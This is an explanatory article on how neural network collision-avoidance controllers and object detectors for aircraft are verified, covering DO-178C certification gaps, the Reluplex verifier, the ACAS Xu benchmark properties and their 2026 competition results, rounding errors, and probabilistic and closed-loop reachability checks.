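# Verifying neural network controllers and object detectors in aircraft

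## How aircraft software is approved and why neural networks do not fit

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a training algorithm has adjusted using examples. Manufacturers and research groups have built neural networks to advise turns that avoid a collision, keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line, recognise obstacles and find the runway during landing. Verification means establishing that a network does what its function requires under the conditions it will meet. Aviation authorities demand evidence of this for any equipment whose failure could hurt someone. Their established way of getting that evidence for software is based on the assumption that people wrote the program and can explain why they wrote each part.

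### From the effect of a failure to a level of rigour

Approval starts with a functional hazard assessment, before anyone has chosen a technology. The applicant works out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or went wrong. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts these failures into five classes by severity. The least severe have no effect on safety, and minor ones have a small effect, such as slightly more work for the crew. A major failure cuts safety margins significantly and may injure passengers. A hazardous failure may seriously injure or kill a small number of people, and a catastrophic one kills several, usually with the loss of the aeroplane.

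Failures with worse effects must be rarer. The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major failures, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours, for catastrophic ones. There is also a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe.

No test campaign can directly demonstrate the last figure, 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. If a system runs for n hours without failing, the usual upper limit on its failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n. Showing 10⁻⁹ per hour would therefore take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. For hardware, engineers can instead combine the measured failure rates of parts. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers cannot use this method for software, because two copies of a program contain the same mistakes.

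Authorities therefore look at how the software was developed. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined process meant to keep errors out of requirements, design and code. The more severe the possible effects of a failure, the more rigorous the process must be. The required rigour is set by the development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no safety effect. The level depends on the function the software performs, so the same technique can be used at different levels. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a network that recognises which lamp is connected to an aircraft computer. The same idea serves a level A function in emergency lighting and a level D function in cabin lighting.

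Applicants do this by following several industry standards. ARP4754B covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761A covers the safety assessment. Applicants use these two to break functions down into systems and then into single items of software or hardware, and to assign each item a level. DO-254 covers the electronic hardware and DO-178C the software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has largely harmonised guidance on the same standard, which is numbered ED-12C in Europe.

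### What DO-178C requires

Under DO-178C, a project has to show evidence that it has met the objectives that apply at its level. Developers first write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They refine these into low-level requirements, detailed enough for a programmer to code from, and then write the source code. They keep trace data between all these layers, so that a reviewer can follow every requirement to the code that implements it and every line of code back to a requirement. Testers derive tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs.

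Structural coverage analysis comes last and checks the earlier steps. While the requirements-based tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody asked for.

A line of code might issue a warning if the landing gear is up and the altitude is below 500 feet. Statement coverage needs one test in which the warning goes off. Decision coverage needs the whole condition to be true in one test and false in another. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires showing that each part of the condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests. According to Jama Software's *What Is DO-178C?*, a vendor's guide, level A software needs all three kinds of coverage, level B needs the first two, level C needs only statement coverage, and levels D and E need none.

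### Why the demands lose their meaning for learned weights

The first problem is traceability. According to *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), it breaks down where requirements no longer flow down to explicit lines of code. A network's code consists of a few routines that multiply, add and compare, and a reviewer can easily trace those to a requirement such as "evaluate the network". But the weights determine whether the network reports a runway, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, judge it practically impossible to map the weights to functions and conclude that a network cannot meet the traceability objectives.

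An applicant might try to classify a neural network's weights as configuration data, which DO-178C allows for tables that change what software does without changing its code. The standard then requires the applicant to verify all the behaviour that results from the data, which is practical for a small table but, according to Dmitriev and colleagues, not for a large network.

Structural coverage has the opposite problem of being too easy to achieve. The DeepXplore paper, which presents a tool for testing neural networks, reports that one randomly picked input reached 100 per cent code coverage, a result that Dmitriev and colleagues cite. Apart from loop counters, the code of a simple network contains hardly any decision except whether a sum is above zero, and one loop applies that decision to thousands of sums. A single image will normally make some sums positive and others negative, so it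 exercises both outcomes. Even MC/DC adds nothing, because the decision has only one condition. An applicant could therefore satisfy the strictest coverage criterion in the standard with one photograph and learn almost nothing about the network.

Testing against the high-level requirements carries over best to neural networks, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it does for ordinary code. With ordinary code, a tester can argue that one input represents a whole class of inputs, because a reviewer can read the code and see why it treats them all the same way. Nobody can identify such classes by reading a network's weights, and the network may give different answers for two images that look the same to a person.

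Dmitriev and colleagues found a way to meet DO-178C at level D. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements from which programmers write the code, and point out that the standard has no objectives for low-level requirements at that level. Ordinary methods then satisfy the remaining objectives. This reading of the standard seems right, but the approach works because level D does not require anyone to examine the software's internal workings, so it does not help at level C or above.

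The industry's diagnosis is much the same. In 2019, two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, formed a joint committee. Its first publication, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), was a gap analysis. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) later condensed the gap into three contrasts between existing standards and machine learning. Existing standards assume engineering from knowledge, while machine learning works from data. They also assume a design that people made for other people to understand and audit, and source code that traces to functional requirements.

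AIR6988 also raises problems that have no counterpart in DO-178C, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Gaps in the training data can produce unintended behaviour that conventional methods are poor at predicting or detecting. Another problem is connecting a component with a known error rate to systems whose designers expect deterministic behaviour. A detector that misses one object in a thousand may be working as its developers expect, but the approval scheme has failure rates only for hardware, so there is no obvious place to enter that number. The committee has since been drafting a standard for learned components, ED-324, which EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists as under development.

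### What a ReLU network computes

If the process by which a network came about says little about its behaviour, the alternative is to examine the finished network as a mathematical object. Many of the networks that researchers have tried to verify for aircraft are ReLU networks ("rectified linear unit"), which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For layer k, with weight matrix Wₖ and biases bₖ,

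xₖ = max(0, Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ).

The last layer usually leaves out the maximum. After training, the developers freeze the weights, so the network used in flight is a fixed function f from inputs to outputs.

This function consists of flat pieces. For any fixed pattern of units that are on (positive) or off (zero), the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input. This makes exact reasoning possible in principle, but the number of pieces makes it difficult, since 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰.

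The inputs and outputs of an aircraft's neural network largely determine what can be proved about it. An advisory controller takes a few physical quantities, such as the distance, bearing and speed of another aircraft, and scores each possible advisory. The system then issues the advisory with the best score. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are advisory controllers. A regressor outputs one or more continuous quantities. In taxiing, it takes a camera image and estimates the crosstrack error, which is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and that line. An object detector also takes an image, but returns a list of bounding boxes, each with a class such as "runway" and a confidence. Developers score a box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box, which is the area where the two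 overlap divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

### Properties, proofs and operating conditions

A property is a statement that for every input in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y, and one is enough to refute the property.

A network with one input and two hidden units illustrates how the proofs work. For input x, its output is y = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1). The property "for every x from 0 to 2, y lies between 0 and 1" is true. If the range of x extends to 3, the property is false, and x = 3 is a counterexample because it gives y = −1.

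Bound propagation, the way to attempt a proof that takes the least computation, computes guaranteed limits on each unit from the limits on the input. For x from 0 to 2, the first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y lies between −2 and 2. These limits are correct but too loose to settle the question. Tighter limits come from treating the cases where the second unit is off and on separately. It is off up to x = 1, where y = x, and on beyond that, where y = 2 − x. In both cases y stays between 0 and 1, which settles the question.

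A verifier, the program that does this work, is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if it settles every query given enough time. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because it sometimes returns "unknown". Splitting on every undecided unit makes the method complete, but the computation required can double with each unit. Soundness matters more for approval, since an unsound verifier can pass a faulty network. Even a sound proof applies only to the network that the verifier analysed, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that differences between the training environment and the avionics computer can introduce subtle discrepancies.

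For an advisory controller, engineers can write X in physical terms: all encounters in which the other aircraft is far away, for instance. Images do not allow this. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels is a list of about 6.2 million numbers, and no formula picks out the lists that show a runway. Researchers therefore often start from one real image x₀ and ask for local robustness, the property that no change within a stated size ε alters the decision:

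for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, argmax f(x′) = argmax f(x₀).

The first condition means that no single pixel value changes by more than ε, and argmax picks the output with the highest score. For a regressor, the second condition becomes a limit on how far the estimate may change, and for a detector it can be a minimum IoU. Local robustness covers only images close to x₀, and a network that is wrong about x₀ can still satisfy it by being wrong about those images too. A slight turn of the camera can change many pixels by far more than ε, which puts the resulting image outside the range covered.

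An applicant would like to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) defines the ODD as the description of the inputs the component is designed to handle. In practice it is a list of conditions with limits, such as daylight, a minimum visibility and a maximum distance from the runway. These conditions describe the world, but the network receives only pixels. One way to connect the two is an image generator, a learned or geometric model that turns an aircraft state into the camera image expected there. A proof that uses an image generator is only as reliable as the generator.

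### Kinds of check

Most of the evidence about these networks comes from five kinds of check. Unlike a proof about the network alone, a closed-loop proof covers the network and the moving aircraft together over many time steps, by computing the reachable set. This is the set of all states the aircraft can get into from given starting states.

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
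|---|---|---|
| Proof about one network | A property holds for every input in the set, including inputs nobody tried | That the property captures safety, or what happens after many decisions in a row |
| Closed-loop proof | The aircraft never enters a forbidden state from the given starting states | Anything that the model of motion, sensors or images leaves out |
| Search for failures in simulation | Concrete situations in which the system fails | That no failures remain, or that those found would occur in real flight |
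| Statistical test | An upper limit on the error rate, at a stated confidence | Very low rates, or performance in conditions unlike the test data |
| Run-time monitor | Detection in operation of the kinds of error it looks for | That the network is correct, or that a safe alternative exists when the monitor rejects its output |

A run-time monitor can also affect a function's level. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2021) notes that the level depends on both the severity of a failure and how the system architecture mitigates it. A designer can therefore try to rely on a conventional monitor for safety, which DO-178C handles well, and assign the network a lower level. This works only if the monitor can recognise a wrong output without solving the network's task, which is fairly easy when a second instrument measures the same quantity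 but hard when the camera is the only source.

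## Proving properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Since 2017, researchers have tested their verifiers on 45 neural networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks advise the aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. They have only a few inputs, all physical quantities, and are small enough that a complete verifier has a realistic chance of proving or disproving a property.

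### From a lookup table to 45 networks

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that the networks were developed to save memory. ACAS X is a newer relative of the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which all large commercial aircraft must carry. The designers of ACAS X treat an encounter as a decision problem under uncertainty and compute the best advisory for each situation in advance, weighing the risk of collision against needless alerts. ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, advises only horizontal manoeuvres. Its advisories fill a table of more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified avionics hardware. A group that included Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who also co-wrote *Reluplex*, therefore trained a neural network to replace the table. Developers later replaced this single network with 45 smaller ones, which give an answer faster.

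Each of the 45 networks has 300 ReLU units, in six hidden layers of 50, and about 13,300 weights and biases. At four bytes per number, the 45 networks together take up about 2.4 MB.

The system works from seven quantities, and five of them are inputs to the network:

- the distance ρ from the ownship (the aircraft carrying the system) to the intruder (the other aircraft), in feet;
- the angle θ at which the intruder lies, measured from the ownship's heading;
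- the angle ψ between the two aircraft's headings;
- the speed of the ownship, in feet per second;
- the speed of the intruder, in feet per second.

The remaining two quantities determine which network the system uses. One is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. The other is τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values from 0 to 100 seconds. Each combination has its own network, making 45 in total. Researchers number the networks by previous advisory and then by τ, so network 2-9 is for a previous advisory of "weak left" and the ninth value of τ, 100 seconds.

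Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Earlier work on certifying collision-avoidance logic included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider such testing insufficient for the networks, which also accept every input value between those tested.

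### How Reluplex looks for a counterexample

Reluplex is both the name of the paper and of the verifier it presents. Earlier tools built for the purpose could handle perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units in a single layer. A very small network is enough to explain the difficulty:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with x between −1 and 1.

Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so bound propagation puts y between 0 and 2. But the two units are never both positive. Splitting the input range at zero gives y = −x for negative x and y = x for positive x, so the true range of y is 0 to 1.

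Splitting on every unit of an ACAS Xu network could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. They put off splitting for as long as possible, hoping that most units never need it.

Reluplex searches for a counterexample to a property and proves the property if it shows that none exists. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for finding values that satisfy a list of linear equations and stay within given limits.

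A ReLU unit is not linear, so Reluplex represents it by a pair of variables, one for the weighted sum going into the unit and one for the value coming out. In the example, call these p and p⁺ for the first unit, and q and q⁺ for the second. The network then becomes three linear equations,

p = x, q = −x, y = p⁺ + q⁺,

and two conditions that are not linear, p⁺ = max(0, p) and q⁺ = max(0, q). During the search, Reluplex allows variables to stray outside their limits and pairs to violate their ReLU condition. It then repairs the violations one at a time.

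Katz and colleagues run the method on this network to check whether any x from 0 to 1 gives a y from 0.5 to 1. The search starts with every variable set to zero.

| Step | x | p | p⁺ | q | q⁺ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y to 0.5, and p⁺ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p⁺ should equal max(0, p), which is 0 |
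| Raise p to 0.5, and adjust x and q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is yes, with x = 0.5, and the search found it without a single split.

The adjustments in the table rely on an operation called a pivot. At any moment the equations express some variables, the dependent ones, in terms of the others, the free ones, and the procedure can directly change only the free ones. To correct a dependent variable that has a wrong value, the procedure first rewrites the equations so that this variable swaps places with a free one.

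Now suppose Reluplex must check whether y can reach 1.5 for some x between −1 and 1. The equations and limits alone would allow p⁺ = q⁺ = 0.75. But making p match p⁺ requires x = 0.75, and making q match q⁺ requires x = −0.75, so each repair undoes the other. Once a pair has needed five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, here based on the sign of p. If p is at least 0, q cannot be positive, so q⁺ is 0 and y is at most 1. If p is at most 0, p⁺ is 0 and y is again at most 1, so y cannot reach 1.5 in either case.

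Two further techniques keep the number of cases down on real networks. Reluplex derives tighter limits for the variables as it searches, and once those limits force a unit to be on or off, Reluplex no longer needs to split on that unit. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the rest. When a case ends in a contradiction, Reluplex also identifies which earlier split caused it. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, the search can drop the three later ones at once.

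Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks. Every problem had a solution, and each solver had four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds on each. The best of the other solvers, the commercial optimiser Gurobi, solved three quickly but ran out of time on the five that required it to split the problem into cases.

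### The ten properties of 2017

Katz and colleagues then wrote ten properties that the networks ought to have and checked each on the networks to which it applies.

| Property | Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower: score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2 | Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
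| 3 | Intruder close ahead and head-on: never clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proved | 8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder close ahead, slower, same heading: never clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6 | Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
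| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | Intruder near, previous weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous strong left: clear of conflict | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Of the 171 queries, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and 5 in a time-out. The solved queries took about ten days of computing in total. This was a large advance for 2017 because the proofs cover all of the infinitely many inputs in each set, on networks with far more units than earlier tools could handle.

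The formal properties are much narrower than their descriptions. Property 6 is described as applying to distant intruders in general, but its formula covers only those whose heading is within 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees, of opposite to the ownship's. It also excludes intruders within about 40 degrees of straight ahead. The proof does not apply to an equally distant intruder on a crossing course.

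Property 3 is limited in a different way, because it covers only aircraft that are less than a second from meeting. The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, and each aircraft is flying towards the other at 960 feet per second or more. A strong turn begun at that moment would move the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet before they met. The property is a reasonable check that the networks do not report an obvious danger as clear, but it is no evidence that their advice would have prevented the danger, which depends on the whole sequence of advisories leading up to it.

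For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which network 2-9 disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to remove it by retraining the network.

Reluplex also checked local robustness at five arbitrary inputs of one network, with the maximum change to the input, δ, set to five values from 0.01 to 0.1. For three of the inputs, no change up to 0.1 altered the advisory. For the other two, no change up to 0.025 altered it, but Reluplex found a counterexample at 0.05. Proving robustness took much longer for larger δ. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and four hours at δ = 0.1.

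These results are difficult to translate into requirements. The inputs are in feet, radians and feet per second, so a single δ makes sense only if they are scaled to comparable ranges. An engineer would then have to convert δ back to the original units to find out which sensor errors it covers. A failed test also doesn't always indicate a fault, because the right advisory has to change somewhere between a distant intruder and a close one, and any point near that boundary will fail. Katz and colleagues therefore expect engineers to set an acceptable threshold for each point individually.

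A stronger version, global robustness, requires that small input changes never cause large score changes anywhere in the input space. To check it, Reluplex has to analyse two copies of the network at once, which doubles the number of units. Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

### Who decides whether a property is right

Katz and colleagues checked Property 2 on 36 networks, and it failed on all but one. They explain that the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. All 36 are for situations in which that advisory was a turn, so they may recommend a turn even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable.

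The verifier showed that 35 networks did not satisfy the formula and produced a counterexample for each. Whether to change the networks or the formula depended on what a collision-avoidance system is for, which cannot be computed from the networks' weights.

The explanation given is also incomplete. A preference for repetition explains why the previous advisory, say weak left, might score better than clear of conflict. But Property 2 only requires that clear of conflict not come last. For it to come last, the network must also rank right turns above it. A preference for repetition doesn't explain why turns in the opposite direction to the previous advisory would rank higher, though there may be a good reason for this too.

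For property 8, the developers had the lookup table as an independent reference, and when the network disagreed with it, they decided to retrain the network. For property 2, they relied on their understanding of how the networks behave in general. Two of the people who wrote the properties had also helped to build the networks, so the same small group set the requirement, ran the test and excused the failure. This is normal for a research prototype, but it would be weak evidence in an approval project, because a requirement that the developers can withdraw after a failure does not constrain them much. An authority would want a reason based on the safety assessment, reviewed by someone other than the developers.

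Later researchers also reused the formula without the judgement. Property 2 is still a benchmark, and they describe the inputs that violate it as unsafe.

### The same queries in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, includes the ACAS Xu properties among its benchmarks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Verifiers check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 queries. Each verifier has 116 seconds per query, which keeps the whole set within six hours. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

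Three of the thirteen tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) solved all 186 queries, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. CORA, NeuralSAT and nnenum each solved at least 183.

Verification is now much faster, partly because the leading tools run on graphics processors. Ladner and colleagues list the run times without saying which property each row belongs to, but the order is easy to work out. If the rows follow the numbering of the properties and networks, the only violations of properties 3 and 4 are on networks 1-7, 1-8 and 1-9. Katz and colleagues had left out exactly these networks, presumably because "clear of conflict" is a reasonable advisory when the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute.

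PyRAT has since proved property 1 on all 45 networks, in less than 3 seconds each. In 2017, the check had timed out on four of them. Checking property 6 took 50 hours in 2017, but Vibecheck did it in 8 seconds. The check of property 7 also timed out in 2017, and the property is now known to be false. All three leading tools found a counterexample within 2 seconds, so network 1-9 does advise a strong turn in some situation where the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds. As with property 2, someone responsible for the system would have to say whether that is a fault.

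The best tools still combine bounds with splitting, but they start from much better bounds. Simple bound propagation keeps only a lowest and a highest value for each unit and forgets how the units depend on the input. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, keeps a linear function below and another above each unit's output. If the weighted sum z going into a unit lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

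In the small example above, this gives max(0, x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. Using the same α for both lower bounds gives y ≥ 0. Linear bounds therefore produce the true range, 0 to 1, without a split.

These bounds also become loose over several layers. α,β-CROWN first tunes the values of α to tighten the bounds as far as it can. If this does not settle the query, it uses branch and bound. It divides the problem into cases, computes bounds for each, discards the cases in which the bounds rule out a counterexample, and divides the rest again. A graphics processor can handle many cases at once. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a step that the developers added a year earlier. It also removes the parts of a case where the bounds already rule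 out a counterexample.

Because the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, a tool can often divide the input ranges instead of splitting the units. For example, it might halve the range of distances and then the range of speeds. PyRAT does this on small networks. It propagates zonotopes instead of linear functions. Zonotopes are geometric shapes that record how several values vary together.

Two other entries help show how difficult the queries now are. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients, then tries linear bounds once, without splitting. It solved 92 of the 186 queries, so about half of the benchmark no longer needs a complete verifier. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code, and it came second in the competition overall. Its perfect score on ACAS Xu is encouraging, but a bug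 in any of these tools could produce a false proof, which the competition can detect only if another tool finds a counterexample.

Researchers have since moved on to harder questions about the same networks. The competition's new file format can express properties, such as global robustness, that involve several networks or several runs of one network. Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks use this format, with 50 queries each. One, judging by its name, concerns monotonicity, meaning that an output should only move in one direction as an input grows. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its queries. Only α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries in the other benchmark.

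### Rounding errors

A mathematical proof about a network treats its weights and values as exact real numbers. Computers round nearly every result, and the outcome can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. Rounding may therefore make the verifier's result wrong, and it may make the network's outputs differ slightly between computers.

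The Reluplex algorithm is sound, but rounding errors could make its implementation unsound. Katz and colleagues used 64-bit floating-point arithmetic because a query can take millions of pivots and exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 pivots, the program substituted its current values into the original equations and added up the discrepancies. If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, it rebuilt its working equations from the original ones. Most runs needed at most two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues say this precaution increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness.

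Proofs are more exposed to this problem than counterexamples, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, while a false proof leaves nothing to check. Researchers are working on verifiers that write out their proofs for a separate program to check, and the organisers of VNN-COMP name this as a long-term requirement.

PyRAT's developers instead account for rounding in the bounds themselves. In 2025 they described the tool as sound under floating-point arithmetic. The 2026 description limits that claim to runs on CPUs, so it does not cover runs on the GPUs that make such tools fast.

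Katz and colleagues checked property 2 on 36 networks, finding violations in 35 and proving the property for one. On the same networks, the 2026 tools found violations in 34 and proved the property for two. The result for at least one network has therefore changed. Possible causes include rounding in the 2017 work and a small difference between the two versions of the property or the networks.

The competition had to change its rules for borderline cases. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that met the conditions to within a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the property being checked. One tool could correctly prove the original property while another correctly found a counterexample to the loosened one.

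Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the input conditions exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still receives full points, but a tool that claimed a proof is not penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also uses rounded arithmetic, so a case very close to the boundary could give a different result on another system.

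An avionics computer rounds its calculations, so if two advisories have almost the same score, a proof about exact numbers does not establish which one the aircraft will issue. An applicant could prove a slightly stronger property, in which the required advisory wins by more than the largest possible rounding error. None of the ten properties includes such a margin.

### How probable a violation is

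VNN-COMP counts a property as violated whether the counterexamples fill half of the input set or a tiny corner of it, a difference that matters a great deal in a safety assessment. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) compute guaranteed bounds on the probability that property 2 holds when the inputs vary at random.

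They assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Their method divides the input space into boxes and uses linear bounds to sort them into three groups: boxes where the property holds everywhere, boxes where it fails everywhere, and undecided ones. If the inputs vary independently, the probability of landing in a box with sides from aᵢ to bᵢ is a simple product,

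P = ∏ᵢ ½ [erf((bᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2 σᵢ)) − erf((aᵢ − μᵢ)/(√2 σᵢ))],

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of input i, and erf is the error function found in any mathematical library. Adding up the safe boxes gives a lower limit on the probability that the property holds. Subtracting the unsafe boxes from 1 gives an upper limit. The undecided boxes make up the gap between the two.

The method then further divides the undecided box with the highest probability. Li and colleagues sample points in the box, keep mainly those close to the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, and fit a regression tree to them. A regression tree is a simple model that divides space by a series of cuts, which here become the edges of the new boxes. Cutting every box in half would waste effort on regions far from any violation.

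They report results for nine of the networks. For network 3-1, the property holds with a probability between 0.923 and 0.972, so about 3 to 8 per cent of the assumed inputs violate it. For network 5-3, the probability is between 0.973 and 1.000. The 2026 competition tools found a counterexample on that network, so the property is false there, but violations may be very rare. The calculations took between 47 seconds and about six and a half minutes. Plain halving of the boxes did not finish within two hours on any of the nine.

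It is not entirely clear which property these figures describe. In the 2017 version, clear of conflict must not have the worst score. Li and colleagues write that it must not have the best, which would make the sensible advisory for a distant, slow intruder count as unsafe. Their numbers fit the 2017 version better. Network 1-6 applies when the previous advisory was clear of conflict, and the networks favour repeating the previous advisory, so under Li and colleagues' wording the property should almost always fail, but the reported probability that it holds is at least 0.984.

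The probabilities also depend on the assumed distribution. To turn one into a failure rate, an applicant would need a distribution taken from real air traffic and an estimate of how often such encounters happen per flight hour. The bounds would have to be much tighter too, because the narrowest gap between them in the nine results is 0.015, while the limit for a hazardous failure is on the order of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

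## Checking ACAS Xu networks over a whole encounter

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single advisory. But the system issues a new advisory every second, so an encounter that starts at the edge of its range can involve more than a hundred decisions. A network could pass every check on individual advisories and still lead to a collision. If it alternated between right and left turns, for example, each advisory might be defensible by itself while the aircraft flew roughly straight into the intruder.

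Closed-loop verification covers the whole encounter. The forbidden state is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time.

### Following every encounter forwards

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) carried out such a check on two systems they had built because parts of ACAS X were not public. HorizontalCAS issues the same five turn advisories as ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS resembles ACAS Xa, the version for large crewed aircraft, and issues nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Their networks are smaller than those of ACAS Xu, with five hidden layers of 25 units. They need only three inputs because the intruder always flies level in VerticalCAS, and in HorizontalCAS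 the ownship always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185.

For VerticalCAS, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Divide the possible states into cells. Julian and Kochenderfer used 653,600 boxes, each covering a small range of relative altitude, ownship climb rate and τ, which here is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The boxes are narrowest where the altitudes are close.
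2. For each cell and each previous advisory, work out which advisories the network can issue anywhere in the cell. ReluVal, a verifier that combines bound propagation with splitting of the input ranges, answered 52.5 million such queries in 5.5 hours of processor time.
3. Mark all cells with the largest τ, 40 seconds, as reachable. Move each marked cell forward by one second under every advisory possible in it, and mark every cell that the result touches.
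4. Repeat the third step until a marked cell is a near mid-air collision or the set of marked cells stops changing.

The third step is simple arithmetic. If h is the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, v the ownship's climb rate and a its acceleration, then one second later

h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a.

Suppose a cell contains altitudes h from 200 to 210 feet and climb rates v from 0 to 2 feet per second, and the network can only advise a descent there. The pilot responds with an acceleration of −12.2 feet per second squared. After one second, h′ is between 204.1 and 216.1 feet and v′ is between −12.2 and −10.2 feet per second. If the network can also advise "clear of conflict" in that cell, the pilot may accelerate up or down by as much as 3 feet per second squared, so the procedure adds a second box with h′ between 196.5 and 211.5 feet.

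Every approximation errs towards marking too many cells. An advisory that is possible somewhere in a cell counts as possible everywhere in it, and a moved box that only touches the corner of a cell marks the whole cell. If no marked cell contains a near mid-air collision, the real system cannot reach one, provided the aircraft stay within the assumed limits. If a marked cell does contain one, the danger may be real or may only result from the approximation.

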